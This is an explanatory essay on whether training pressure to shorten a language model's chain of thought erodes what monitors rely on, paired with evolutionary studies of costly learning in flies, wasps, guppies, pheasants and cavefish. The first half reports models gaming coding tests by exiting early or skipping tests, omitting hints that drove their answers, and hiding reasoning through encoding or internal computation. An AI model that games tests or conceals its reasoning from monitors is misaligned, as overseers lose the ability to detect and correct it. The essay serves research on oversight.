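# Whether efficiency pressure in training selects against the explicit reasoning that overseers rely on

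## What overseers read in a model's reasoning, and why its length is costly

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes as it works towards an answer. It may be a few lines long for a simple sum, but it can run to thousands of words for a competition problem, with false starts, checks and changes of plan. AI developers read this text, or have another model read it, for signs that a system is cheating at its task, deceiving its user or exceeding its instructions. Such a reader, human or machine, is usually called a monitor. Generating the text costs money and takes time, so developers have commercial reasons to want less of it. Pressure to shorten the reasoning may select against the parts that monitors need. Evidence on this comes from experiments that shortened the reasoning of language models, and from evolutionary biologists' studies of animals that gained or lost resource-intensive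 brains, senses and learning abilities.

Models first wrote chains of thought because users prompted them to think step by step, which improved their answers. Today's reasoning models write them because of their training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model gets a task whose answer a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or code with tests. It makes many attempts, each a chain of thought followed by an answer. The program checks the answers, and the training algorithm makes the sequences of words that led to correct ones more likely. The standard reward depends only on the correctness of the answer and its format, not on the reasoning (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026).

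It is a little surprising, then, that the reasoning is readable at all. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Models first learn from human writing, so the reasoning that best helps them reach an answer is likely to be in human language too, and training then reinforces it. Because the reward doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains, a plan to cheat can appear there in plain words.

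Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor. While training on coding tasks, a frontier model had learned to pass tests without doing the work, either by quitting the program before all the tests had run or by raising an error that made the testing software skip them. A monitor built on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 60% of these cases when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. The gap was widest for early exits, where the monitor caught 40% without the chain of thought and 93% with it. Monitoring chains of thought was common by December 2026, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

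A model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token takes one full pass through the network (Zhao, Land and colleagues, *Shorthand for Thought*, 2026). Each pass uses computing power and has to wait for the previous token, so a longer chain of thought is slower and more expensive. Zhao and colleagues measured an average of about 10,000 tokens per problem for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, across five mathematics benchmarks, and about 16,700 on the 2025 problems of AIME, an American school competition.

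Developers can cut this bill in several ways, and three of them matter here. The most direct is a length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer responses. In one version, from *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), the reward is

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × (number of tokens).

At that rate, a correct answer that takes 200 tokens gets no reward. Distillation shortens reasoning without using rewards. The developer trains a model on another model's outputs, or on altered versions of its own earlier outputs, and if those are short, the model learns to write short ones. The remaining pressure comes from choices that reduce the compute used for inference, which is the running of a finished model. A customer may select a low setting for reasoning effort, or a developer may deploy a large model that needs few words instead of a small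 one that needs many. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that the small model, given more room to reason, can come close to the large one in capability while being easier to monitor, though it uses more compute. OpenAI calls that extra compute, or any capability given up to make monitoring easier, a monitorability tax.

### Legible, faithful, monitorable

People who call a chain of thought "transparent" may mean any of three things, and an invented example shows the differences. A model gets a multiple-choice question about a patient with chest pain. The prompt also contains a line of metadata that gives the answer as C. The model writes, "Option A slows the heart, which would not help here. Option C widens the blood vessels, which fits the symptoms. So C." Without the metadata, the same model nearly always picks A.

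This trace is legible, since anyone who reads English can follow it, but it is not faithful, because it omits the metadata that actually drove the answer. Monitorability is a monitor's ability to predict some property of the model's behaviour from what it observes, so it depends on the property. This trace makes it easy to predict which option the model will choose, but gives no indication of whether the metadata influenced that choice.

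A trace can also be faithful but nearly illegible, as it would be if the model had written in an obscure cipher that it was copying C from the metadata. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) grade legibility from 0 to 4 and separately grade coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A chain of thought in the wrong language can get full marks for coverage and none for legibility. They use coverage as a substitute for faithfulness, which nobody can yet measure directly because that would mean reading the network's internal computation as a line of reasoning and comparing it with the text. An unfaithful trace can still score well, though. The invented trace about chest pain would probably do so on both scales, since it gives a good argument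 for C.

### The hint test and its score

The standard way round the problem is to plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, applied it to reasoning models in 2025. It goes like this:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
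2. Put the same question again with a hint that points to a particular option. The hint may be correct or deliberately wrong.
3. Keep the cases in which the model moves to the hinted option.
4. Have a judge, usually another model, read each of those chains of thought and decide whether it mentions relying on the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises Chen and colleagues' findings on how often models mention hints they have been given. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, while others presented the answer as information the model had gained through unauthorised access. Averaged over all types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it. Length is therefore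 not a reliable proxy for faithfulness in either direction.

The test is narrow because it checks for a single planted cue, when many things may shape an answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), by Chua and Evans, uses the same design and acknowledges this limit. It also reports that rewording the judge's instructions shifts the absolute rates. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) rejects the test's underlying inference, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Another important limitation, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that its questions were easy enough to answer without written reasoning.

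There is also the awkward fact that a model might have chosen the hinted option anyway. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, set out the correction, which OpenAI's researchers also use. Let p₀ be the probability of the hinted answer without the hint and p₁ the probability with it. Then at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the hinted answers owe something to the hint. If a model picks C 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, R is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If only 30% of its traces for C mention the hint, they report the influence at most 0.30/0.75, or 40%, as often as they should.

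That measures missed cases, but a monitor can also raise false alarms. The most widely used score, g-mean squared, counts both by multiplying the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate. (The g-mean is the geometric mean of the two rates.) If a monitor correctly flags 80 of 100 traces in which a hint changed the answer, and correctly clears 90 of 100 in which it did not, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every trace scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0. One that flags half the traces at random scores 0.25.

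The score depends on hints that change the model's answers. Xiong and colleagues exclude any case in which the hint changes fewer than 5% of outputs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which follows OpenAI's procedure, selects effective hints using one batch of responses and computes the score on a fresh batch, since reusing the first would favour hints that only appeared effective by chance. Bürger and colleagues drop the true negative rate entirely, because a model that would have given the hinted answer anyway may still have used the hint, so the experimenter seldom knows which traces a monitor should classify as not using it.

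### Three ways for reasoning to shrink

The text removed when a chain of thought gets shorter may have been unnecessary. *ExpThink* (2026) describes a training method that cut words such as "wait" and "but" by 78.8% in total and the average number of reasoning steps from 218 to 81, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. An overseer has little reason to miss most of that text, and has less to read. But text that doesn't improve an answer may still help a reader judge it. Zhao and colleagues found that wrong solutions contain more repeated hedging and more unresolved counterarguments than right ones, so a person deciding whether to trust an answer might want to see some of those hesitations.

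Denser notation can also shorten reasoning without losing content. Zhao and colleagues gave models new single tokens for the stock phrases of reasoning, which shortened the traces by 8.1% on average and left them as readable as before. Denser notation harms overseers only when they don't know how to read it. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) use the term "encoded reasoning" for cases where the model relies on conventions that go beyond the ordinary meaning of the words, for instance by hiding digits in punctuation.

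The worst case for oversight is that the reasoning still happens but moves inside the network, leaving the monitor nothing to read. Latent-reasoning designs do this deliberately by carrying intermediate results forward as internal numbers instead of words. An ordinary model can do it partially if it becomes able to carry out internally the steps it used to write down.

When a model's reasoning gets shorter and its answers stay right, length and accuracy don't show whether the model cut waste or now does the same computation internally. A fall in accuracy is more informative. When *Selective Latent Thinking* applied the length penalty given above to a small model, average responses to school maths problems fell from 78 tokens to 29 and accuracy fell from 54% to 36%, which suggests that the model dropped steps it needed and found no replacement for them. When accuracy holds, researchers have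 to alter the reasoning to find out what it was doing. Liu and colleagues remove the chain of thought, paraphrase it, or replace it with irrelevant text of the same length, and each time check how probable the original answer remains. If the answer stays probable after the removal, the model did not need the text. If it becomes improbable after a paraphrase, the model had encoded information in the wording. If it stays just as probable with irrelevant text, the model was using the extra passes through the network and not the content of what it had written.

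### The hypothesis, and the argument from necessity

Training that rewards correct answers and penalizes length should tend to remove sentences that help only an overseer. Suppose the model with the metadata sometimes writes "The metadata gives C, so I will answer C", which is about a dozen tokens long. Under a penalty of 0.005 per token, the sentence lowers the score by 0.06, and the checker gives no credit for it because it looks only at the final letter. Attempts without the sentence score slightly higher and become more common. The difference is small next to the full point for a correct answer, so chance variation between attempts could swamp it. The arithmetic shows the direction of the pressure but not how quickly training would remove the sentence.

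The best-known statement of this concern is a single sentence in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They write that a length penalty might cause a model to "shortcut important reasoning steps". OpenAI likewise lists limits on time or tokens among the ways reinforcement learning could make reasoning harder to monitor. Neither source includes a measurement of the effect. Baker and colleagues observe that a shorter chain of thought leaves fewer tokens to carry a signal, but said in 2025 that they had not yet found this to be a problem in practice.

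Korbak and colleagues also argue that models need written reasoning for some tasks, which counts against this worry. Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer architecture, in which information moves only from early layers to later ones within a single pass. A late layer's results can reach an early layer only through a written token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Since models learn to write from human language, people can by default read this text. If the most serious misbehaviour requires long planning, the plan must appear in the text, and a length penalty could not remove it without also removing the model's ability to carry it out.

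Early measurements were encouraging. Emmons and colleagues scored five reasoning models on hard benchmarks and found that, for correct answers, legibility averaged at least 97% of the maximum and coverage at least 95%. The industry has largely accepted the case for readable reasoning. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, recommends architectures that need written text for long reasoning, other things being equal. It also warns that "technical and commercial pressures" could end the opportunity to oversee models through their written reasoning.

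The argument has two limits. First, the threshold for "long enough" rises as models learn to solve more without writing anything, so the argument covers fewer tasks. Taylor and colleagues report that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Second, much of what monitors now catch may appear in reasoning that the model doesn't need to write out. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the need to think out loud from the propensity to do so, and they admit that nobody knows how much of monitoring's success so far depends on each. Reasoning that the model needs has some protection from a length penalty, because losing it would also mean losing correct answers, but reasoning written out of habit has no such protection.

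Bürger and colleagues show that a chain of thought can omit an important influence on the answer even when the model needs the reasoning to answer correctly. They gave open models from the Qwen and Gemma families difficult diagnosis problems and kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right answer without written reasoning. In at least 19% of the correct responses in these cases, the patient's sex had influenced the diagnosis, and the reasoning almost never mentioned it. They suggest that a model may need text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then account for something like the patient's age in a single pass, without writing anything. They expect monitoring to become reliable only when the model needs many consecutive steps to work out the thing being monitored. Writing down an influence that takes one step doesn't help the model, and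 a length penalty slightly lowers its reward for doing so.

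## Flies and wasps bred to learn faster

Learning has similar benefits and drawbacks for animals. It lets an animal adjust its behaviour to its experience, but it requires time and nerve tissue and involves mistakes, so natural selection should preserve it only where the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Comparisons between species are weak evidence on this, because any two species differ in many ways besides how well they learn. Breeding experiments provide stronger evidence. Biologists start several populations from one stock, make learning advantageous in some of them, and check after a number of generations whether learning has improved and what else has changed.

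### A breeding experiment on learning

Mery (2003), in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, describes an experiment of this kind that he and Tadeusz Kawecki ran on wild fruit flies from Basel. In each generation, 150 adults from each population spent nine hours in a dark cage, where they could lay their eggs on two dishes of fruit jelly, one orange and one pineapple. For the first three hours, one of the jellies also contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies avoid. The experimenters then replaced both dishes with quinine-free ones, and did so again three hours later. To breed the next generation, they took 250 eggs laid in the final three hours, all from the fruit that had been free of quinine at the start. A fly therefore left more offspring if it connected the bitterness with one fruit and still avoided that fruit at least three hours later.

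The experimenters put quinine in the pineapple jelly in one generation and the orange jelly in the next, so an inborn preference for either fruit helped only half the time. Eight populations went through this procedure, and eight more served as controls. The control flies went through the same nine hours, and the experimenters bred from eggs on the same fruit each time, but neither jelly ever contained quinine, so the flies had nothing to learn from. Mery reports results for 51 generations, with a few interruptions.

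In ordinary artificial selection, the breeder picks parents by their test scores alone, however badly they do in other respects. In Mery and Kawecki's design, which they call experimental evolution, a fly that learned well but laid few eggs had no advantage, so a large enough loss of eggs among good learners would have prevented any improvement in learning.

Selection improved the flies' learning. In the first generation, quinine had no measurable effect on where the flies laid later. From generation 15, the selected flies laid a significantly larger share of their eggs on the right fruit than the controls did. In later tests, they learned faster and remembered longer. One 45-minute session with quinine shifted their choice, while control flies needed three sessions to learn to avoid pineapple and five to avoid orange. After five sessions, the selected flies still showed the effect three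 hours later, whereas the controls had lost it within two. But after seven sessions the two groups chose almost identically, so selection had not increased how much a fly could learn from prolonged training.

The improvement also appeared with apple and tomato in place of orange and pineapple. Kawecki's later review, *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, reports that in at least one set of selected populations it extended to a task with a different behaviour, different stimuli and a punishment the flies perceived through another sense.

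### What the fast learners lost

Building and maintaining the nerve tissue for learning takes energy even if the animal never learns anything. Biologists call this a constitutive cost. An operating cost, or cost of use, arises when the animal takes in, stores or recalls information. An animal that relies on learning also wastes time and makes mistakes while it is inexperienced.

Mery tested whether faster learning carried a disadvantage even when flies weren't using it, by studying larvae, which had never met the egg-laying task. He put ten eggs from a fast-learning or a control population in a vial with ten eggs from a white-eyed laboratory strain, and counted the adults of each kind that emerged. When the larvae had 125 mg of yeast to share, the fast-learning and control populations did equally well. With 50 mg or 25 mg, larvae from the fast-learning populations competed worse. Inbreeding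 might have weakened them, since an insecticide accident in generation 27 had shrunk several populations, one of them to about 20 adults. Mery therefore crossed the fast-learning populations with one another, and the controls with one another, which should have restored some of the lost vigour, but the fast-learning larvae still competed worse than the controls.

Fast learners may also die sooner. Burger, Kolss and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Ability and Longevity*, found that flies from populations selected for better learning had shorter lives, by 15% according to The New York Times (2008), but no loss of resistance to drying out. They also tested flies from populations selected for long life. When young, these flies learned almost 40% less well, though the difference disappeared with age. Because the trade-off appeared in both comparisons, it is less likely to be an accident of one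 set of flies.

The evidence on food is less symmetrical. Mery predicted that selection for stronger larval competition would reduce learning, and *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) comes close to testing this. Flies that had adapted to poor food over generations learned less well, but in the same study selection for learning had no detectable effect on how well flies tolerated poor food.

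Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether using the ability to learn reduces how many eggs flies lay. They trained flies every day for 24 days. Each day the flies spent three hours with bitter quinine in one fruit, then had three hours to lay eggs without quinine, and spent the night on plain agar with a little yeast, which kept them short of food. The fruit containing quinine changed daily. Other flies from the same populations followed the same routine without quinine. From about day 12, trained flies from the fast-learning populations laid progressively fewer eggs than their untrained relatives. In the control populations, which showed no detectable learning under these conditions, trained and untrained flies laid about the same number of eggs.

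Fast learners that were given no lessons laid as many eggs as the controls, so having the ability did not in itself reduce egg-laying. Among those given lessons, only two of the five fast-learning populations showed a clear decline, and one showed no sign of it. By the last six days, the populations that still learned best tended to have the largest drops in egg-laying, though this correlation (−0.93) is based on only five populations.

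### Wasps that paid almost nothing

Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, looked for the same drawbacks in *Nasonia vitripennis*, a parasitoid wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Females spent an hour feeding on pupae on blue or yellow paper, then a short time on the other colour with no pupae. A day later, the experimenters released them in groups of ten into a T-shaped maze with one colour at each end. They applied artificial selection in four lines, choosing the next generation's mothers from the females that learned quickly. In four control lines, they picked mothers at random.

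They scored learning with an index that adds up the results for the two colours:

index = (% correct after blue training − 50) + (% correct after yellow training − 50).

An index of 0 means the wasps chose as if they had learned nothing, and 100 means every wasp went to the colour it had associated with food. Ten generations of selection raised the index from 23 to 34, or from about 62% to 67% correct choices.

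The selected wasps matched the controls in body fat, leg length (a standard measure of body size), number of mature eggs and number of offspring. Earlier work on the same lines had found no difference in brain size. The selected wasps' better memory after one day did not weaken their later memory, since they did at least as well as the controls over the following four days.

The effect on survival is less clear. The selected wasps' risk of dying at any given time was an estimated 22% higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 12% lower to 69% higher, so the result is compatible with a large increase in risk or none. The wasps had water and honey throughout the survival test, whereas selection harmed Mery's fly larvae only when food was short, so a test under comfortable laboratory conditions may miss such harm. The wasps had also been through only ten generations of selection, compared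 with 37 when Mery tested his larvae.

The only sign that fast learning has a cost came after selection stopped. If fast learning reduces the number of offspring, slower learners should become more common once the experimenter stops selecting, and the ability should decline. Otherwise, it should stay about the same, apart from chance changes. After generation 10, Liefting and colleagues stopped selecting in one set of lines and selected only once every six or seven generations in another. In generation 32, the lines without further selection scored 16.6 points above the controls, compared with 25 points for those with occasional selection. Liefting and colleagues interpret this gap as a slow return towards the baseline, and so as evidence of a small constitutive cost.

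That evidence is weaker than it looks. Scores varied so much between generations that the experimenters compared lines only within generation 32, and did not measure a fall from generation 10. The extra rounds of selection could have raised scores in one set of lines while scores in the other stayed the same. Even if the return was real, about two-thirds of the advantage remained after 22 generations without selection.

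### A trade-off without a shared budget

The usual explanation for such trade-offs is a limited energy budget, in which energy used by the brain is unavailable for eggs, growth or the immune system. This explanation predicts a negative correlation between learning and another trait, but such a correlation can have other causes. Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues (2025), in *Nematode mind*, list shared genetic or developmental constraints, and selection that favours particular combinations of traits. They studied nematode worms with a defect in one gene that helps control the activity of other genes. These worms developed faster and died sooner under stressful light. They also tended to do worse at learning to avoid a smell, although they learned to approach one as well as normal worms did. A gene that helps regulate many processes could produce such a pattern without any one trait taking energy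 from another.

Two genes can also be inherited together because they lie close to each other on a chromosome. If one improves learning and its neighbour weakens larvae, selection for learning will spread both. Mery thinks this is unlikely in his flies, because the stock came from about 2,000 individuals and had stayed large for some 14 generations before selection began, but he can't exclude it. The cause matters in practice because an energy shortage should stop mattering when food is plentiful, while a link between neighbouring genes should last only until reproduction separates them.

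Mery and Kawecki consider whether memory itself could explain the drop in egg-laying under daily training. A fly that has learned to avoid orange one day and pineapple the next might treat both as unsuitable and hold back its eggs, without diverting any energy to learning. But if such confusion were the whole explanation, the worst-affected populations should have done badly at both learning and laying. Instead, the best learners laid the fewest eggs relative to their untrained relatives. A trade-off in energy between learning and reproduction fits that pattern better, though Mery and Kawecki say they have no direct evidence that resources moved from one to the other.

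Other flies show no such link. Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*, crossed 12 inbred lines in all 144 combinations. They measured learning, survival and growth on poor food, and resistance to a bacterial infection. Each trait varied genetically, but they found no genetic correlation between learning and any of the others. Twelve lines is a small sample for detecting a moderate correlation, so they could have missed a weak trade-off. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that better learning always makes flies less able to cope with hunger or disease.

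### When learning pays

A cost matters only in comparison with a benefit, and the benefit of learning depends on what the animal would have done without it. A simple calculation shows how. Let r be the probability that an animal's experience points it to the right choice, and f the probability that its inborn preference would have been right anyway. If c is the cost of learning, in the same units, learning pays when

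r − f > c.

Suppose experience leads to the right choice 90% of the time and the inborn preference does so 50% of the time. Learning is then worthwhile as long as the process of learning takes away less than 40% of the benefit of a right choice. If the inborn preference is right 95% of the time, learning is worse than following it, even if the process takes nothing away. Learning also fails if conditions change so fast that past experience is no better than a guess.

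Conditions in Mery and Kawecki's first experiment were close to ideal for learners. Quinine always marked the wrong fruit, and because the right fruit alternated, no fixed preference could be right more than half the time. Mery calculates that by generation 23 better learning gave the selected flies a 15% advantage in reproductive success over the controls, assuming nothing else differed.

Dunlap and Stephens tested how the evolution of learning depends on how reliable experience is and how much the environment changes. Liefting and colleagues cite their work to support the prediction that learning is beneficial where conditions vary but remain partly predictable within a lifetime. Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues (2012), in *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain the existence*, extend the idea to flexible behaviour in general. They expect flexible behaviour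 to do best in moderately variable environments, and fixed habits to do best where conditions hardly change or change too much to follow. They say this framework still needs testing.

A population may lose some of its ability to learn when that ability becomes less useful. The New York Times (2014) described an experiment by Brian Hollis and Kawecki in which male flies became worse at learning after a few dozen generations of enforced monogamy. Males normally search for females on rotting fruit and fight off rivals. A male that is given a mate presumably has less use for whatever learning contributes to this competition.

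### From learned to inborn

In a stable environment, an inborn response can have advantages over a learned one. If pineapple is always the wrong fruit, a fly that avoids it from birth makes no mistakes while learning and doesn't need to remember a lesson. In a population that at first copes by learning, a gene variant that makes the right response a little more likely without experience will spread because its carriers make fewer errors. As more such variants accumulate, the response comes to appear without any training, a process biologists call genetic assimilation. Where learning carries a fitness penalty, selection should then also reduce the ability to learn a response that the flies already have.

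Theorists disagree about whether learning speeds up or slows down the evolution of inborn responses. Learning could slow it by hiding genetic differences. If a fly with a poor inborn preference soon learns to behave like a fly with a good one, selection barely favors the second. But a 1987 simulation by Hinton and Nowlan suggested that in a new environment, learning can help the inborn response reach its best value sooner.

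Mery and Kawecki tested this with flies for which the right fruit never changed. In half the populations they always bred from eggs laid on orange, and in the other half from eggs laid on pineapple. In each half, they also used quinine to teach some populations to avoid the wrong fruit. At the start, flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange and 42% on pineapple. After 23 generations, the inborn preference for orange had risen to 72% in the untaught orange populations. It was weaker in the taught ones, so learning had slowed the change. In the pineapple populations, learning sped up the change. The untaught populations laid only 47% of their eggs on pineapple, while the taught ones laid about 55% there even when tested without quinine.

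Mery suggests that the result depended on the flies' starting preference. When flies already lean towards the right fruit, learning brings nearly all of them close to the best behaviour and hides their remaining inborn differences. Flies that strongly prefer the wrong fruit seldom visit the right one, so they have little chance to discover that it is better. A small inborn shift towards the right fruit then gives them more experience of it, and learning magnifies the shift. But these flies preferred orange only slightly at the start, and Mery calls any conclusion about the model premature. Another possible explanation is that flies like to lay eggs where others have laid. Learning that moved the whole group to pineapple could have let individual preferences for pineapple take effect.

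Learning also improved in the populations with lessons, even though the right fruit never changed. The improvement was clear by generation 23 for pineapple and by generation 46 for orange. The calculation above explains why this is possible. The benefit of learning depends on how often the inborn preference leads to the right choice, and a fly that lays 42% of its eggs on the right fruit can gain a lot from a lesson, even in a constant environment. In the pineapple populations, the inborn and learned responses therefore grew together. After 47 generations the inborn preference was still far from complete, and the experiment had not reached the stage at which learning becomes useless and selection removes it.

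### Memory in starving flies

An animal can also avoid a drawback of learning without losing the ability to learn. Mery and Kawecki later found that forming long-term memories makes flies less able to withstand shortages of food and water. In a 2013 study, Plaçais and Preat found that flies deprived of food switch off this form of memory, which helps them survive. Liefting and colleagues cite both findings.

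The loss of resistance to water shortage comes from forming memories, rather than from being better able to learn. Burger and colleagues had found that flies bred for better learning withstood drying out as well as others did. A test on flies that aren't forming memories can therefore miss a harm that appears as soon as they do. The switch also works within a single fly's lifetime, without changing its genes, so a population can come through a food shortage with its capacity for long-term memory intact.

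## Guppies bred for larger brains, and cavefish that lost their eyes

In the fly and wasp experiments, biologists selected for behaviour and then looked for physical drawbacks. Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues instead selected for brain size in guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad. They then tested whether a larger brain improved learning and what else had changed.

### Breeding for brain size

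*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) describes the method. Weighing a guppy's brain requires dissecting the fish, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two clutches of young before killing and measuring the parents. Because longer fish have heavier brains, they fitted a line relating brain mass to body length and scored each fish by how far its brain mass lay above or below the line. They began with 75 pairs in each of three populations. In each population, the offspring of the 15 pairs with the highest combined scores founded a large-brained line, and those of the 15 lowest-scoring pairs founded a small-brained line. The researchers repeated the selection within each line in every generation.

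After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the two kinds of line, while body size did not differ. By the fifth generation the gap in brain size was 15.4%, and the lines also differed by 11.9% in number of neurons, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* (2020).

*The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013), a reply to critics, describes a numerical task at which large-brained females did better. The experimenters placed a card with two symbols on one side of a fish's tank and a card with four on the other. During training, they put food only on the side with the number the fish was meant to learn. In the test, they provided no food and recorded which side the fish swam to first.

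The critics, the biologists Healy and Rowe, doubted that the result had much to do with cognition. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training and so had fewer chances to learn, or large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal and colleagues answer that the fish got no other food during the experiment, and that untrained fish from the same lines did not differ in this preference. They also found no difference in appetite in a separate test of 24 fish, but a test that small could have missed a modest difference.

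Males were hard to motivate with food, so the maze experiment in *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) used a female as the reward. Large-brained males learned the maze faster than small-brained ones. But the advantage doesn't extend to every aspect of learning. In the 2020 experiment, which used 96 females from the seventh generation, the rewarded option switched repeatedly, and brain size did not predict the strategies the fish used to adapt.

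The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. The smaller guts fit a hypothesis that Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed in 1995 for humans and other primates, in which a smaller digestive system offsets the energy needs of a larger brain because both organs use a lot of energy. Aiello was wary of generalising from the guppies. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she says that species seem to support large brains through various trade-offs, and that she would like to see similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

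### The same brains, with and without predators

To test whether a larger brain helps a guppy survive, Kotrschal and colleagues built six artificial streams and put 800 adult fish in each, with equal numbers of males and females and of large-brained and small-brained fish. For the first six weeks the streams held no predators. Only 57 of the 4,800 fish disappeared, and brain size did not affect which ones. The researchers then added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors every week.

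By week 20, an estimated 50.2% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6% of the small-brained females. Among males the figures were 38.3% and 40.0%, too close to tell apart. The researchers did not systematically observe the predator hunting, but they think large-brained females were better at evading it. Large-brained males are more colourful than small-brained ones, which may make them easier to see and cancel any benefit of a larger brain, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

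As a rough calculation, suppose a female's reproductive success is her chance of surviving multiplied by the number of offspring she has if she survives. Large-brained females then come out ahead in the streams with predators as long as they have no more than 13% fewer offspring than small-brained ones (1 − 43.6/50.2). Without predators, they have no survival advantage to offset having fewer offspring. The researchers also fed the fish almost as much as they would eat every day, so the result is little evidence of how large-brained guppies would do when hungry.

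### Pheasants that were slow to change their minds

Better learning can also be associated with earlier death. In *The quick are the dead*, Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018) reared pheasant chicks in Devon and taught them which wells in a board hid a mealworm, by position in 2014 and by colour in 2015. The experimenters then swapped the rewarded and empty wells, and measured how much each bird improved between its first 15 choices and its last 15. At ten weeks old, the birds went into an open-topped pen on a farm, from which they could fly into the surrounding country.

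Of the 154 birds in the analysis, 76 were alive 60 days later. The survivors had improved about 30% less after the swap than the birds that died. Heavy birds survived better if they had learned the first association quickly, while light birds survived better if they had learned it slowly.

This is a correlation, and not a very secure one. The effect of slow reversal was similar in both years, but when the researchers analysed each year separately, it was statistically significant only in 2014. In that year they counted a bird as dead when their cameras stopped recording it. The score is also imperfect, because a bird that adjusted to the swap within its first 15 choices would have had little room to improve.

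If the effect is real, energy is probably not the reason. Madden and colleagues found that birds quick to reverse were no lighter at release. They also found no birds that had starved, although scavengers had left too little of the carcasses for reliable autopsies. They suggest that inflexibility itself was useful on this farm. There were 36 feeders full of wheat outside the pen, so a pheasant that settled on one and ignored the alternatives would have eaten well and met fewer predators. That would fit what Niemelä and colleagues predict, that fixed habits do best where conditions hardly change. On this account, flexible learning harmed the birds through the behaviour it led to, regardless of how much energy it used.

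### What eyes cost a cavefish

The guppy and pheasant studies cover a few generations at most. The best-studied case of a species completely losing an energy-intensive ability is the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*. Some populations live in rivers and have normal eyes, while others live in caves and as adults have only a remnant of an eye, sunk into the socket and covered by skin. Surface fish colonised the caves at least five times, and the two forms can still interbreed, so researchers can cross them to trace the genes behind their differences.

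In *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2015) measured how much energy the eyes and the visual part of the brain use. According to Susan Milius in Science News, they kept excised eyes and brains alive with artificial blood and compared the tissues' oxygen consumption. Vision's share of resting energy fell from 15% in a 1-gram fish to 5% in an 8.5-gram fish, because the eyes and brain grow more slowly than the rest of the body.

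Those savings are substantial for a young fish, but cavefish save more by having no daily rhythm in their metabolism. In *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014) found that surface fish use more oxygen during the day, while cavefish do not, and that cavefish use 27% less energy as a result. William Jeffery, who studies the same species and was not involved in the work, told Milius that he would have expected vision to use more energy if saving energy were a key reason cavefish lost it.

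Cavefish also still use energy to build an eye. The eye forms in the embryo, and then the lens dies and the rest degenerates. In the larva, retinal cells keep dividing, but they die about as fast as they form. Culver, Kowalko and Pipan therefore think that any important energy saving comes from not maintaining eyes in later life (*Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, 2023).

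### Why the eyes went

A saving of 15% helps a fish survive only if food is short. Most researchers have assumed food is short because no plants grow in a dark cave, but Culver and colleagues point out that few have checked. Charles Breder, who spent more time than most watching these fish in caves, doubted that food limited them. But conditions may have been harsher when the fish first arrived, and darkness makes food harder to find even where there is plenty.

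Another cavefish is an argument against the energy explanation. *Eigenmannia* finds its way by generating an electric field, which can take up to a quarter of the energy it uses. A cave population has lost its eyes but still produces strong fields. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* (2020) concludes that these fish have enough food, so saving energy probably did not drive the loss of their eyes. But even a hungry fish might do best to keep its electric sense and lose its eyes, because only the electric sense works in the dark.

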